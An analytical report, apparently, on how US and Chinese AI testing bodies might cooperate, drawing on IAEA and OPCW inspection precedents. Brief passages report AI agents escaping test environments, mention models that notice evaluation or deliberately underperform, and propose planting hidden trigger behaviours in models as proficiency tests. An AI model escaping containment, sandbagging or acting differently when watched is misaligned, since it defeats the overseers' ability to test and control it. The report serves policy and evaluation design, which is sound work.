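If the presidents agreed to compare tests for dangerous biological knowledge, CAISI could draft a proposal, but the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies would want to check it for secrets, and Bessent's staff would have to send it to Beijing. There, He Lifeng's staff might pass it to the CAC, which would probably need the Shanghai AI Laboratory or another institute to explain the science. No single body could approve the proposal, though any of them could delay it.

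The Asia Society's main evidence is the 2024 Geneva meeting, where generalist diplomats and White House staff ran the American side. The channel disappeared when the administration changed. But this is a single case, and the channel's end could also be explained by Chinese suspicion of American proposals and the incoming Trump team's lack of interest, neither of which better testers would have changed.

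Broader evidence suggests that technical skill lags behind formal authority. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a World Internet Conference programme that Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh lead, assessed how ready 24 countries were to manage frontier AI risks. Most were fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and verification. The assessment used public information, so it could have missed classified testing.

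### Better institutions without more trust

The Asia Society accepts that mistrust between the two governments is fundamental, but says bureaucracy is why even periods of political will produce little. This leaves open how much the governments would achieve with better institutions if they trusted each other no more than they do now.

The record of military contact between China and the United States is discouraging. When a Chinese balloon crossed American territory in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to use the two countries' existing crisis telephone link, but the Chinese military did not connect the call, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. China had also suspended several military dialogues and the climate talks in 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Armed forces have both expertise and authority in their own field, so a lack of either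 cannot explain why the military channels failed.

However, the military contacts resumed, and in November 2026 officers were reviewing a year's conduct under their safety rules. The Geneva talks, by contrast, left almost nothing behind to restart. Staff and agreed rules probably make a dialogue easier to restart, even if they cannot stop a government from breaking it off.

Technical skill can also reduce the need for trust. If a Chinese developer says that its open-weight model refuses to help with hacking, CAISI can download the model and check. This requires competent staff but not Beijing's cooperation. Chinese testers, however skilled, cannot check a closed American model this way because they cannot download it.

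At the present level of mistrust, better institutions could probably produce an exchange of methods, more accurate incident warnings and some independent checks on open-weight models. They could not persuade either country to open its unreleased models or limit what it builds. Those results would be much less than an arms control treaty, but they would cover most of what was promised in the 2026 dialogue.

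Stronger institutions might even add to the mistrust. The Asia Society observes that close cooperation between the US government and American AI companies reinforces Beijing's impression that the companies are becoming part of the national-security state. CAISI is also an awkward diplomatic partner because it assesses Chinese models, sometimes in a politicised setting. In Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, the consultant Paul Triolo warns that publicly attributing Chinese progress to illicit copying makes technical talks harder. American models face accusations too. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, says Alibaba stopped using Anthropic's Claude internally after a Chinese vulnerability database reported a "backdoor" in it. A counterpart that also publishes such findings would bring these disputes into the meeting.

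### An agency and an association

CAISI is a US government agency. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research organisation, CnAISDA describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' testing institutes, but it leaves model testing to its members.

If CAISSI gave CnAISDA unpublished test tasks, one of the association's members would have to run them. CAISSI might not know which member, or how many others would see the tasks. If the results looked wrong, CAISSI would have no head of testing to call, and the association probably could not order a member to repeat the work.

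The American agency is not a very dependable partner either. It still had no permanent director in November, according to the Associated Press, so a Chinese institute could reasonably ask who would lead it by the end of a joint project.

#### The consolidation proposal

The Asia Society thinks the dialogue could push China to consolidate its frontier testing in a smaller, empowered group of CnAISDA members, and considers this desirable. It does not name the members. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the industry ministry's CAICT are the obvious candidates because they run the most relevant tests. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also has relevant skills, but American trade restrictions on it would make its participation awkward.

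To be "empowered", the group would need at least permission to share methods with foreigners, access to Chinese models before release, and somebody obliged to act on its findings. Many parties would have to agree to this:

- The planning commission (NDRC), which apparently oversees CnAISDA, would have to support the change.
- The industry ministry would have to let CAICT take on the role.
- The CAC would have to use the group's findings in its compulsory testing, or at least tolerate a second centre of testing.
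- The security ministries would want a say in what went abroad.
- Developers would have to show unreleased models to a group that included the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has its own stake in Chinese AI development.

China's rival institutions are unlikely to agree to consolidate without an instruction from the top, and the Asia Society itself gives a reason to doubt that one will come. It describes Chinese AI governance as "fragmented by design", with Xi Jinping balancing responsibility among senior leaders. Cai Qi sits above the internet regulator, Ding Xuexiang oversees science and planning, and He Lifeng handles trade talks with the United States. A dialogue with one confirmed session seems a weak reason to change that division. China also made CnAISDA an association partly to avoid choosing between rival institutions, and consolidation would force that choice.

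Even a successful consolidation could cause problems. Institutions left out of the group might stop sharing their work with it, and foreign testers might lose contact with good researchers outside it. If the group gained real security powers, its staff might lose the freedom to talk to foreigners, which is already a problem with the American NSA as a partner. Chinese officials may also resent reorganising their institutions to suit Washington. A Chinese expert quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China says that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone had defined.

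A smaller step would avoid most of these problems. China could authorise a contact team of a few people from CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, with a written mandate from the planning commission, and let every member keep testing as before. This would not give China a strong national evaluator, but it would give CAISI a clear point of contact.

### Matching counterparts by subject

Sheehan would choose a different existing Chinese institution as the counterpart for each subject. For compulsory testing and technical standards, he recommends the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the bodies under it, particularly the standards committee TC260 and its new working group on AI safety. The science ministry would discuss where the technology is heading, the industry ministry practical applications, and the Foreign Ministry international rules.

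Sheehan thinks the planning commission could lead the whole delegation. It coordinates AI policy across the government, although outsiders know little about how. It also has close ties to He Lifeng, who chaired it until 2022 and whose protégé runs it now.

Sheehan can accept counterparts with less authority than the Asia Society wants because he needs less from them. He expects the most important AI safety measures to be domestic, not promises exchanged between countries. On this view, an exchange achieves something if a Chinese official brings home a better way of testing. That official needs permission to talk and some influence over Chinese standards, but not the power to commit China to anything. The Asia Society wants counterparts that can define risk thresholds and sustain agreements, which takes much more authority. Sheehan's standard seems high enough for the exchange of testing practices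 that Bessent described.

But matching counterparts by subject is difficult because some Chinese bodies have no American equivalent. The CAC had no clear counterpart in the United States in early 2024, according to Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024), and it still has none. CAISI can discuss how to run a test but has no experience requiring companies to undergo one. The CAC's officials know most about controlling political content, on which Americans have little to exchange. The CAC would therefore need to bring experts from the Shanghai AI Laboratory or a similar institute to any session on severe risks.

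Sheehan also cautions that the United States cannot simply pick its counterparts, since China will negotiate over both delegations. Sheehan correctly expected He Lifeng to be Bessent's counterpart. The planning commission's role remains unconfirmed. China's Commerce Ministry said follow-up would continue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Foreign Ministry, which Sheehan had thought might well lead, is probably not in charge. When a reporter asked its spokeswoman on 8 October about the dialogue's next meeting, she suggested asking the "competent department", according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

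The main candidates on each side have different strengths.

| Candidate | Testing skill | Authority | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | |
| CAISSI | Most experience with frontier models | None over releases | Unsettled leadership, and a role in tracking competition with China |
| NSA | Strong on hacking | Decides which models the June 2026 order covers | Spies on foreign networks and keeps its methods secret |
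| Energy Department | Classified nuclear and radiological tests | None over releases | Can share few of its tests |
| Treasury | None | Leads the dialogue and has the president's confidence | Few AI staff, and a part in chip restrictions |
| State Department's arms control bureau | No known model testing | Handles strategic stability and arms control | Its methods may not suit commercial products |
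| **China** | | | |
| CAC, with TC260 | Strong on content, growing on severe risks | Runs compulsory testing and writes binding rules | Little experience with foreign officials |
| NDRC | No known model testing | Coordinates AI policy | Unclear how well the coordination works |
| CnAISDA | Only through its members | None of its own | Cannot commit its members |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT | Most relevant known work on severe risks | None over releases | Need a mandate, and have ties to the industry they test |
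| Foreign Ministry | None, so it relies on outside experts | Represents China abroad | Cannot direct the other ministries |
| Ministry of State Security | Some, on software vulnerabilities | Intelligence and state security | Likely to be as secretive as the NSA |

No candidate is good enough alone, but a delegation can combine several. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that both countries pair senior officials with technical experts. On the American side, the Treasury could lead while CAISI handled the technical work, with the Energy Department joining when the subject required it. On the Chinese side, the planning commission or He's own staff could lead, with TC260 and the Shanghai AI Laboratory as the experts. This would be much quicker than building a new institution, but it would work only if the same people attended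 each time, because a delegation has no permanent staff to remember what its members learned.

The Asia Society also wants an American coordinator who can draw on every agency and talk to industry. Trump named Jay Clayton as his AI czar in October, according to CNA. Clayton can call on the agencies, but Chinese testers may be reluctant to share their methods in a process he coordinates because he is an intelligence chief.

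### A worked exchange on biological misuse

Suppose CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory both want to know whether a model could help an untrained person do the kind of laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon. The following trial and its numbers are hypothetical.

The teams choose a harmless stand-in, a routine undergraduate procedure that uses a safe organism. Each team recruits 60 volunteers and tests a model from its own country. Half of the volunteers may use only the internet, and the other half may also use the model. In the American trial, 9 of 30 people (30%) succeed with the internet alone and 15 of 30 (50%) succeed with the model. In the Chinese trial, 9 succeed without the model and 10 with it.

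The American model seems to help by 20 percentage points and the Chinese one hardly at all, but the American difference could be due to chance because the margin of error with groups this small is about 24 points either way. The test would need roughly 90 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real effect of that size. The teams could do this calculation together without revealing anything about their models.

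The two teams could then compare their written instructions, time limits, scoring rules and how much practice the volunteers had with the model. If the groups without a model did much better in one country, the teams would know that the volunteers or the conditions differed, and could fix this before arguing about the models. Both teams could also test the same two older open-weight models, one from each country, to see whether their methods agreed.

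#### What would stay secret

The teams could safely share the trial design, the statistics, the checks on automated scoring and methods for spotting models that deliberately underperform. They would have to stop sharing once a test involved real weapons knowledge. An expert's answer key to questions about a dangerous pathogen would itself be a partial set of instructions. Transcripts could be just as dangerous to share, and a record of where untrained people got stuck would show an attacker which obstacles matter most.

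Some results are also dangerous, because an attacker who learns that a particular open-weight model gives good advice on one stage of the work knows which model to download. The test questions lose their value if they leak, because developers could train models on them, deliberately or by accident. Even a list of topics could reveal which steps a government considers hardest.

For models already on the market, a possible compromise is for both sides to agree on a method and a threshold in advance. One side could then tell the other in confidence that a model had crossed the threshold, without sending the questions or transcripts. The recipient could run its own secret test if the model had open weights, but for a closed model it would have to decide how far to trust the warning.

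#### Why requests for access alarm Washington

Chinese researchers have argued that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system itself. They are right technically, because comparing methods does not show whether the other team applied them honestly to its newest model. But the Asia Society notes that people in Washington can easily read this argument as pressure to share sensitive American technology.

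The request is particularly hard to grant for biological testing, because testers would need a version of the model with its safeguards off. The United States would be giving a rival the most dangerous form of an unreleased model, along with answers that could help train a Chinese one. MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude access to American models from the agenda, which is probably necessary at the start.

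Chinese officials could fairly argue that the exchange is already unequal, since CAISI can study China's open-weight models without permission. But the expert quoted in AI Safety in China wants reciprocity in evaluation methods and red-teaming, which each side could offer without giving the other access to its closed models.

Some American arguments for holding talks may also make Chinese testers cautious. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), Chow reports the view of Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, that talks show the United States where China is succeeding and failing and help it understand vulnerabilities it might exploit. A Chinese tester who read this would have good reason to withhold failed runs. The Network's pilot suggests this would be a serious loss, since its teams found their mistakes by reading each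 other's logs.

### Cyber or biological risk first

The Asia Society says the American and Chinese governments already recognise cyber and biological misuse as risks. It suggests that biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks might be easier to discuss early on, because neither government wants third parties to gain these capabilities. Cyber is more sensitive because the United States accuses China of hacking US critical infrastructure and stealing technology from US companies.

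Cyber has some advantages as a first subject. AI agents have already broken into real systems, so nobody needs to be convinced that the danger exists. Tests are also easier to score. But a good hacking test may contain attack methods that an intelligence agency would like to use or wants to keep secret, and the American benchmark is classified. The teams could use public hacking puzzles, as the Network did, but frontier models are now so good at hacking that the teams would probably learn little from them.

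A harmless biological trial would remain informative for longer, because part of the difficulty is what an untrained person can do in a laboratory, but it would be slow and expensive. The institutions are also less ready for it. Neither the American review under the June 2026 order nor the Energy Department's known tests cover biological weapons, and the Asia Society sees no sign that China's technical institutes have the kind of relationship with biosecurity experts that CAISSI has. The subject is politically difficult as well, because the two governments have blamed each other over the origins of Covid-19.

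Biological misuse looks like the better first subject for comparing test methods, provided both sides use only harmless stand-ins. Cyber risk belongs first in the incident channel, where either side can give a useful warning without explaining how it tests for cyber capabilities.

Loss of control may be an easier subject than either. At a Brookings event in October, Sheehan suggested discussing how to test for it, how to deal with models that notice they are being evaluated, and how to build test environments that actually contain a model, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Both countries have a reason to care, since OpenAI's agents and Moonshot's Kimi K3 have escaped from test environments. A better-built environment protects whoever uses it and need not contain weapons knowledge. At the same event, Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective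 sharing", starting with limited information and publicly known incidents. The 2026 escapes would suit this approach, although a company might object to describing network weaknesses it had not yet fixed.

### What unofficial expert meetings can do

Brookings and Tsinghua University have held twelve rounds of an unofficial dialogue on AI and security since October 2019, according to Yaqi Li's essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, published by China Focus. Private foundations pay for the dialogue, so it could continue through a trade war and two changes of American president. The participants have published a glossary of AI terms with American and Chinese definitions side by side, which they updated in January 2026. American and Chinese testing teams would need a similar glossary to compare results, since they might otherwise use the same word for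 different tests.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which are more technical, have brought together leading scientists from both countries five times since October 2023. At the Beijing session in March 2024, participants agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons. In Shanghai in July 2025, they discussed deception by AI. These statements are not binding, but they let scientists find out where they agree before officials have to take a position.

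Little of this work reaches the people who make policy. For example, there is no process for getting the glossary's definitions into NIST's standards. Li attributes the problem in the United States to a divide between the researchers who attend such meetings and the security specialists who brief Congress. Chinese participants tend to be closer to their government, which gives them more influence at home but makes foreigners wonder whether they are speaking for themselves. Li proposes appointing people to pass results from these meetings to NIST and TC260. This seems sensible and cheap, and TC260's standards feed fairly directly into Chinese regulation.

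The November 2026 report from Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's programme may have a better chance of reaching Chinese officials. Zeng and colleagues in China wrote it for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC hosts, and experts from CAICT, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei contributed. It calls on countries to coordinate evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and others can review it. But no American frontier developer or government body appears among the contributors, so the report is better evidence of what Chinese institutions might accept than of what both countries would.

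Unofficial groups could run the harmless part of the biological exchange. University researchers could recruit the volunteers, publish the results and discover most of the practical problems before either government took a risk. These groups could not handle classified questions or unreleased models, and Chinese researchers would still need to know that their government approved. Chan stressed in October how much a "green light from the top" matters in China.

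The American government currently makes little use of these contacts. The Asia Society finds that US officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, even at international meetings both attended. CAISI could change this by sending two or three of its testers to the next expert meeting. The two governments would not have to agree on counterparts first.

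## Two precedents from weapons inspection

American and Chinese testers could work through an international body instead of dealing with each other directly. Weapons treaties have produced two different designs for such a body. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends its own inspectors to nuclear sites. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also has inspectors, but it relies on national laboratories to analyse samples off site, and those laboratories have to keep passing its tests.

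### What nuclear inspectors verify

The IAEA's inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A government declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where, and the inspectors compare its records with what they find. In a store that should hold 200 sealed containers, for example, they might count the containers, check the seals, and measure the contents of a few. Missing material is a warning sign even without evidence of a bomb, because every nuclear weapon needs uranium or plutonium.

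Inspectors get their power from governments and cannot force their way into a site if a state refuses to admit them. Most states have agreed to inspections through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept them. The treaty also restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment to countries that do not comply, so a government that wants a nuclear power station has a reason to cooperate. The IAEA's board can report a breach to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

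The IAEA's inspection system took a long time to build. The agency dates from 1957, but its first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). The model agreement on inspections came in the early 1970s.

### An "IAEA for AI"

Several academics, companies and public figures, including the UN Secretary-General, called for an AI version of the agency in 2023. Belfield's paper, which went online in July 2025, works the idea out in more detail. His International AI Agency would set safety standards for frontier models, monitor whether countries and companies kept to them, and help more countries benefit from the technology. He expects it to develop in five phases:

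1. Testing institutes evaluate the generation of models that includes GPT-5 and Claude 4, giving governments evidence of how serious the risks are.
2. The institutes use the Network to share data, test together and perhaps specialise.
3. Governments agree on risk thresholds and safeguards at the international AI summits.
4. Monitoring begins, to check whether companies and governments are keeping their promises.
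5. Inspectors start visiting the largest data centres on a trial basis.

The existing institutes would do most of the early work. Belfield argues that if they agreed on the steps of a good test and their governments wrote those steps into national rules, the result would be an international standard. The agency could then concentrate on checking compliance and leave much of the testing to the institutes.

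Monitoring could begin with simple checks, such as whether a company had published the safety policy it promised, and later extend to computer hardware. In one technique that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. Inspectors visiting the site could examine a random selection of chips to check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring.

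The agency's power would come from a separate treaty on chips, much as the IAEA's comes partly from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a country that failed the agency's checks. Belfield thinks this could work because a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the supply. Many steps in making the chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas each controlled type of nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Chips are also hard to stockpile because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive.

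By late 2026 the institutes had done much of what the first two phases require. The third phase has gone less well because the summits have shifted their focus to economic gain and President Trump has rejected global AI regulation.

### Objections to a central agency

Belfield answers three published criticisms of the idea. One is that governments agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons in 1957 but do not agree about AI. He replies that the main states already see frontier AI as a possible threat to national security, and that evaluations will settle some of the remaining doubts. Events in 2026 partly support him, since Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability helped revive American interest in talks with China. But evidence of danger can also make a government less willing to share access. Worry about the same ability led Washington to keep some models to itself, even when a close ally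 wanted to test them.

Another criticism is that software is intangible, unlike the uranium that inspectors can weigh. Belfield accepts this for a finished model but not for its training. He expects the largest training run of 2030 to use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's and as much electricity as a city of a million people, which would be hard to hide.

This reply has merit, but it makes the agency better at monitoring data centres than at testing models. Inspectors could confirm that every chip in a data centre is doing what the company declared and still not know whether the resulting model could take over a corporate network. Once training ends, a thief could carry the model away on a few storage drives, and running it would not require a giant data centre. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power, or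 if companies learned to spread training across many sites.

The third criticism is that the IAEA itself has failed. Belfield replies that, by most assessments, it has been remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and monitoring for breaches. Its inspectors did find discrepancies in North Korea's declaration in 1992, which gave other governments a warning. Those governments failed to stop the programme, and North Korea later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. An AI agency would also depend on its members to act on its warnings.

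#### China and trade secrets

Belfield doubts that China would join, citing hostility between China and the United States, Chinese anger over chip export controls, and Western fears of espionage. He considers an agency of American allies more likely. It could still harmonise tests, but it would have no right to inspect the developers of the strongest open-weight models.

The chip treaty could in theory give China a reason to cooperate, because passing the agency's checks would offer a way to get the current restrictions lifted. That would require the United States to treat the restrictions as negotiable, but it tightened them in November 2026.

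The nuclear precedent is also weakest for the United States and China. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises both as nuclear powers and does not require them to accept the inspections it imposes on other countries. An AI agency on the same terms could inspect a data centre in Brazil but would need special permission to inspect those in the United States and China, where most frontier models come from.

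Companies' fear of losing trade secrets is another obstacle. It led the American pharmaceutical industry to lobby in the 1990s against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons. Belfield therefore proposes that inspectors look only at chips and their monitoring features. That should reassure companies, but the agency would learn even less about the models.

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a less intrusive alternative, an international organisation that would certify countries instead of inspecting companies, somewhat as the International Civil Aviation Organization does. The new organisation might check that a country had a competent regulator and adequate tests. Belfield sees the two designs as points on a spectrum. Certification would suit governments that refuse foreign inspectors, but the organisation would have to trust much of what national regulators told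 it.

### How a laboratory earns and loses OPCW designation

The OPCW implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. It can send authentic samples, meaning those from real inspections or investigations, for outside analysis only to laboratories it has designated. According to the OPCW's *Scope of Activities of Designated Laboratories* (1997), other competent laboratories may develop methods, prepare reference chemicals or train inspectors.

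Any laboratory in a member state can try to qualify. It needs a quality assurance system, accreditation from a recognised body, and good results in the OPCW's proficiency tests. In these tests, participants analyse samples whose contents the organisers know. For environmental samples such as soil and water, the laboratory must have taken part in at least three of the last five tests. Its three most recent grades must be three As, or two As and a B.

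A new laboratory can start with an easier competency test. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, the organisation also pairs laboratories so that their staff can train together. This could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, although the OPCW does not adjust its tests for that gap.

A designated laboratory must normally take a test every calendar year. If it does badly, the OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its designation, and in either case stops sending it authentic samples. The laboratory can regain its status once it meets the criteria again.

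The OPCW's list of designated laboratories grew from 13 in *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Samples* (2000) to 30 in August 2024. *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 in 24 countries as of March 2026, with four under suspension. Most of the Convention's 193 member states therefore have no designated laboratory. The list includes two laboratories each from the United States, China and Russia, and one from Iran.

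Laboratories need a separate designation to analyse blood, urine and other biomedical samples. In August 2024, 18 laboratories in 14 countries had it. According to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2024), a single C grade or two consecutive B grades can lead to suspension.

### How the OPCW scores its tests

The organisers add several chemicals to the test samples without telling the participants which ones. Participants have 15 days to identify them, and must use at least two analytical techniques and submit all the supporting data. Under the OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997), each correct identification earns a point and each miss loses one. The table shows the scoring for a test with seven chemicals.

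| Chemicals correctly identified | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | A |
| 6 | 6 − 1 = 5 | B |
| 5 | 5 − 2 = 3 | C |
| 4 | 4 − 3 = 1 | C |
| 3 | 3 − 4 = −1 | D |
| Any number, plus one that was not there | None | Fail |

The rule on false positives is severe because a false report of a nerve agent could lead to an accusation against a government. In the test that ended in August 2025, Algeria's laboratory correctly identified six of the seven chemicals but failed because it also reported a chemical that the organisers classed as a false positive. The laboratory is not on the March 2026 list.

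Laboratories also get no credit for a correct answer without evidence. In the next test, which ended in March 2026, a Hungarian military laboratory reported all seven chemicals. The OPCW (2026) found the laboratory's data insufficient for each one and gave it a D.

Results can vary greatly from one test to the next. According to the OPCW (2025), only two of the 17 regular participants got an A in the August 2025 test. In the following test, 12 of 25 did, including all the Chinese, Russian, Iranian, British and American laboratories that took part. The second test may not have been easier, since the two groups of participants differed, but the variation suggests why the OPCW requires several good results before it designates a laboratory.

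The OPCW's permanent staff, the Secretariat, is in charge of the tests, but national laboratories also help run them. One prepares the samples and another evaluates the participants' answers. In the March 2026 test, a South Korean laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one evaluated the answers, so Spanish chemists assessed Chinese, Russian and American work. Participants then discussed the preliminary results and had two weeks to comment. Each of the two assisting laboratories gets an A if it does its job properly, but the OPCW (1997) lets a laboratory count only one such A among its last three results.

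A laboratory that makes a mistake must explain the cause and what it has done about it before it can enter another test. This requirement probably helped the laboratories improve as a group. The OPCW (2000) reported that none of the 20 laboratories that qualified for scoring in the sixth test, in 2000, identified every added chemical with the required data.

### One sample from collection to finding

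Suppose people in a village fall ill after a shell lands nearby, and their government asks the OPCW to investigate. The procedure in this example follows the OPCW's own.

Before setting out, the inspectors decide how many samples to collect and of what kind. They take contaminated soil from the crater, clean soil from a nearby field for comparison, and water, usually about 250 millilitres. If they find what may be pure nerve agent, they dilute it on the spot. They divide samples into portions so that more than one laboratory can analyse them, and they record everyone who handles them.

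The OPCW then sends portions to at least two designated laboratories. It does not publicly name the laboratories, which makes it harder for a government to pressure them.

Each laboratory gets three containers without being told which is which. According to *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, an American laboratory's report, one holds the authentic sample, another a control and the third a blank. The control is the clean soil, and the blank should contain nothing of interest. A laboratory that finds nerve agent in the blank has probably contaminated its own equipment.

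In this case, both laboratories find a substance that forms when sarin, a nerve agent, breaks down. They compare their measurements with reference data, some of it from the OPCW's central database. If no reference exists, a laboratory can make the suspected chemical and measure that. *Synthesis of reference compounds in the 36th OPCW Proficiency Test* describes how Norway's laboratory made six chemicals this way during a 15-day test.

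The laboratories report to the OPCW, which compares their results. If both found the substance in the crater soil but not in the control or the blank, the OPCW has strong evidence that somebody used sarin. If only one found it, the remaining portions could go to another laboratory. The analysis alone does not show who fired the shell. The member states, not the laboratories, decide what happens next, and some may reject the finding. Russia has disputed OPCW findings about chemical attacks in Syria, although Russian laboratories belong to the same system.

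### What AI testing could borrow from the laboratories

The OPCW designed this system for chemicals, so the following application to AI is an illustration. An international body could take an open-weight model and secretly train it to behave oddly in seven ways, for example by writing insecure code whenever a user mentions a certain company. Each testing institute would have 15 days to find the behaviours and would earn points only for those it documented well enough for another institute to reproduce.

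Such a test could have caught the fault in Singapore's first GSM8K score during the Network's pilot, before anybody relied on it. It would also let American and Chinese institutes judge each other's competence without exchanging unreleased models. A third country could prepare the test model, and a fourth could mark the answers.

The OPCW's rules might also make China's internal rivalries easier to manage. The OPCW designates laboratories rather than countries, and several countries have two designated laboratories. Under the same rule, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT could each qualify, so Beijing would not have to merge them or choose between them.

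Controls and blanks could have an AI equivalent too. For example, an institute testing hacking ability could receive three unlabelled models: one new, one with well-known abilities and one too weak to complete the tasks. If the known model scored unexpectedly low, the test would probably be at fault. But an experienced tester might recognise a model from its style, so removing the label would be a less reliable disguise for a model than for a jar of soil.

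The ban on false positives would need changing. The OPCW knows which chemicals it added and can judge what else might have formed in the sample. A model can have strange behaviours that nobody planted, so an institute that reports an extra one may be right. The organisers would have to try to reproduce the behaviour before failing the institute.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A chemical has a fixed structure that a second laboratory can confirm, and an instrument can show that any amount present is below a certain concentration. A model's abilities are much less definite because they vary with the test settings, and no test can rule out an ability under all conditions. Testers of a new frontier model also can't be scored against a list of known dangerous abilities, because nobody has planted such a set in the model.

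If two institutes both find nothing, that may be less reassuring than it seems, because institutes that learn their methods from one another could easily overlook the same ability in a model. Chemists face a milder form of this problem. In the August 2025 test, at least 11 of the 16 laboratories that submitted reports missed the same chemical. If the OPCW had picked two of those 16 at random, the chance that both had missed it would have been at least about 46% (11/16 × 10/15). Many of the 16 were not designated laboratories, so a real investigation should do better.

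Splitting samples is also much harder with a closed model. A laboratory can test a few millilitres of liquid without acquiring a weapons programme, but any copy of a model's weights is the whole product. A rival company could use it and a hostile government could use it for hacking, so an American developer would be very unlikely to send a copy to a Russian laboratory for a second test.

Institutes could instead test the model on the developer's servers, as they often do now. But the developer would know who was testing and might see the questions, so the system would lose much of the secrecy that protects OPCW laboratories. The EU can make a company switch off logs that reveal this information, which would solve part of the problem for European testers. Testers can avoid it altogether with open-weight models, though usually only after release.

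Official tests can also take too long to develop. The OPCW began exercises in detecting biological toxins in 2016. After seven exercises and a trial test, it ran a second trial, on ricin, which ended in March 2026. The OPCW (2026) calls this second trial a step towards an official test, which does not yet exist. Such delays matter less for ricin, which has not changed in that decade, than for AI. Models solved Britain's Zero Energy network the first time UK AISI used it, so an official AI test that took even two years to approve could be obsolete before it was used. An international body would do better to set fixed scoring rules and let institutes replace the tasks every few months.

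The laboratories also depend on OPCW inspectors' right to collect samples, which governments accepted in the Convention. No treaty gives an international body the right to collect an AI model, so even a fully qualified institute might have nothing to test except what developers chose to release. Proficiency tests don't require that right, so the Network could start running them on open-weight models without a treaty. It could also invite Chinese institutes to take part without making China a member.

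## Whether to concentrate testing in a few bodies

Most OPCW members rely on designated laboratories in other countries, but AI testing has no such arrangement. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 11 jurisdictions with an institute or similar organisation that tests AI models, and all of them could ask for the same unreleased model. Governments could let this continue or agree that only a few bodies should do the most sensitive tests.

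### Four ways to organise testing

#### One international body

The most concentrated option is a single body that tests models for every country. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a 2026 summit in India that the world might need something like the IAEA for AI, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that he and other AI executives discussed an international standards forum with G7 leaders in June. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that in July he proposed a US-led version that would set standards and provide impartial analysis of models' capabilities and risks. China instead wants a global organisation open to all countries.

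It is unclear whether Altman's forum would run tests itself or analyse tests run by others. Belfield's proposed agency would leave much of the testing to national institutes. An international body for AI could therefore set the standards without concentrating the testing.

#### A few designated national bodies

Governments could instead name a few national bodies to test models before release, and other countries could rely on their results. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American one in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be patterned on FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates Wall Street brokers under a federal agency's supervision. The new body would write the tests and run those relevant to national security with federal agencies and national laboratories. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30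 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before it could be sold in the United States.

Hassabis hopes this would lead to shared international standards. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questions why foreign companies would submit to American approval, since the only incentive he offers is access to the American market. That incentive is strong for a company that sells there but weak for a Chinese developer that gives its weights away.

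OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* would give more countries a role in testing. Strong national institutions, such as the American testing centre, would develop their own expertise, agree on methods and recognise one another's evidence.

#### A wide network with divided tasks

Before the Network first met in 2024, three researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) proposed dividing its members into tiers. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, describe these roles:

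| Tier | Who would join | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established testing institute | Vote, lead working groups and use all shared resources | Take part in all activities and help run the Network |
| Associate | Countries whose government work on AI safety is just beginning | Join working groups, use some resources and observe decisions | Contribute to working groups and share relevant information |
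| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies | Join particular projects and use some resources | Give expert advice |

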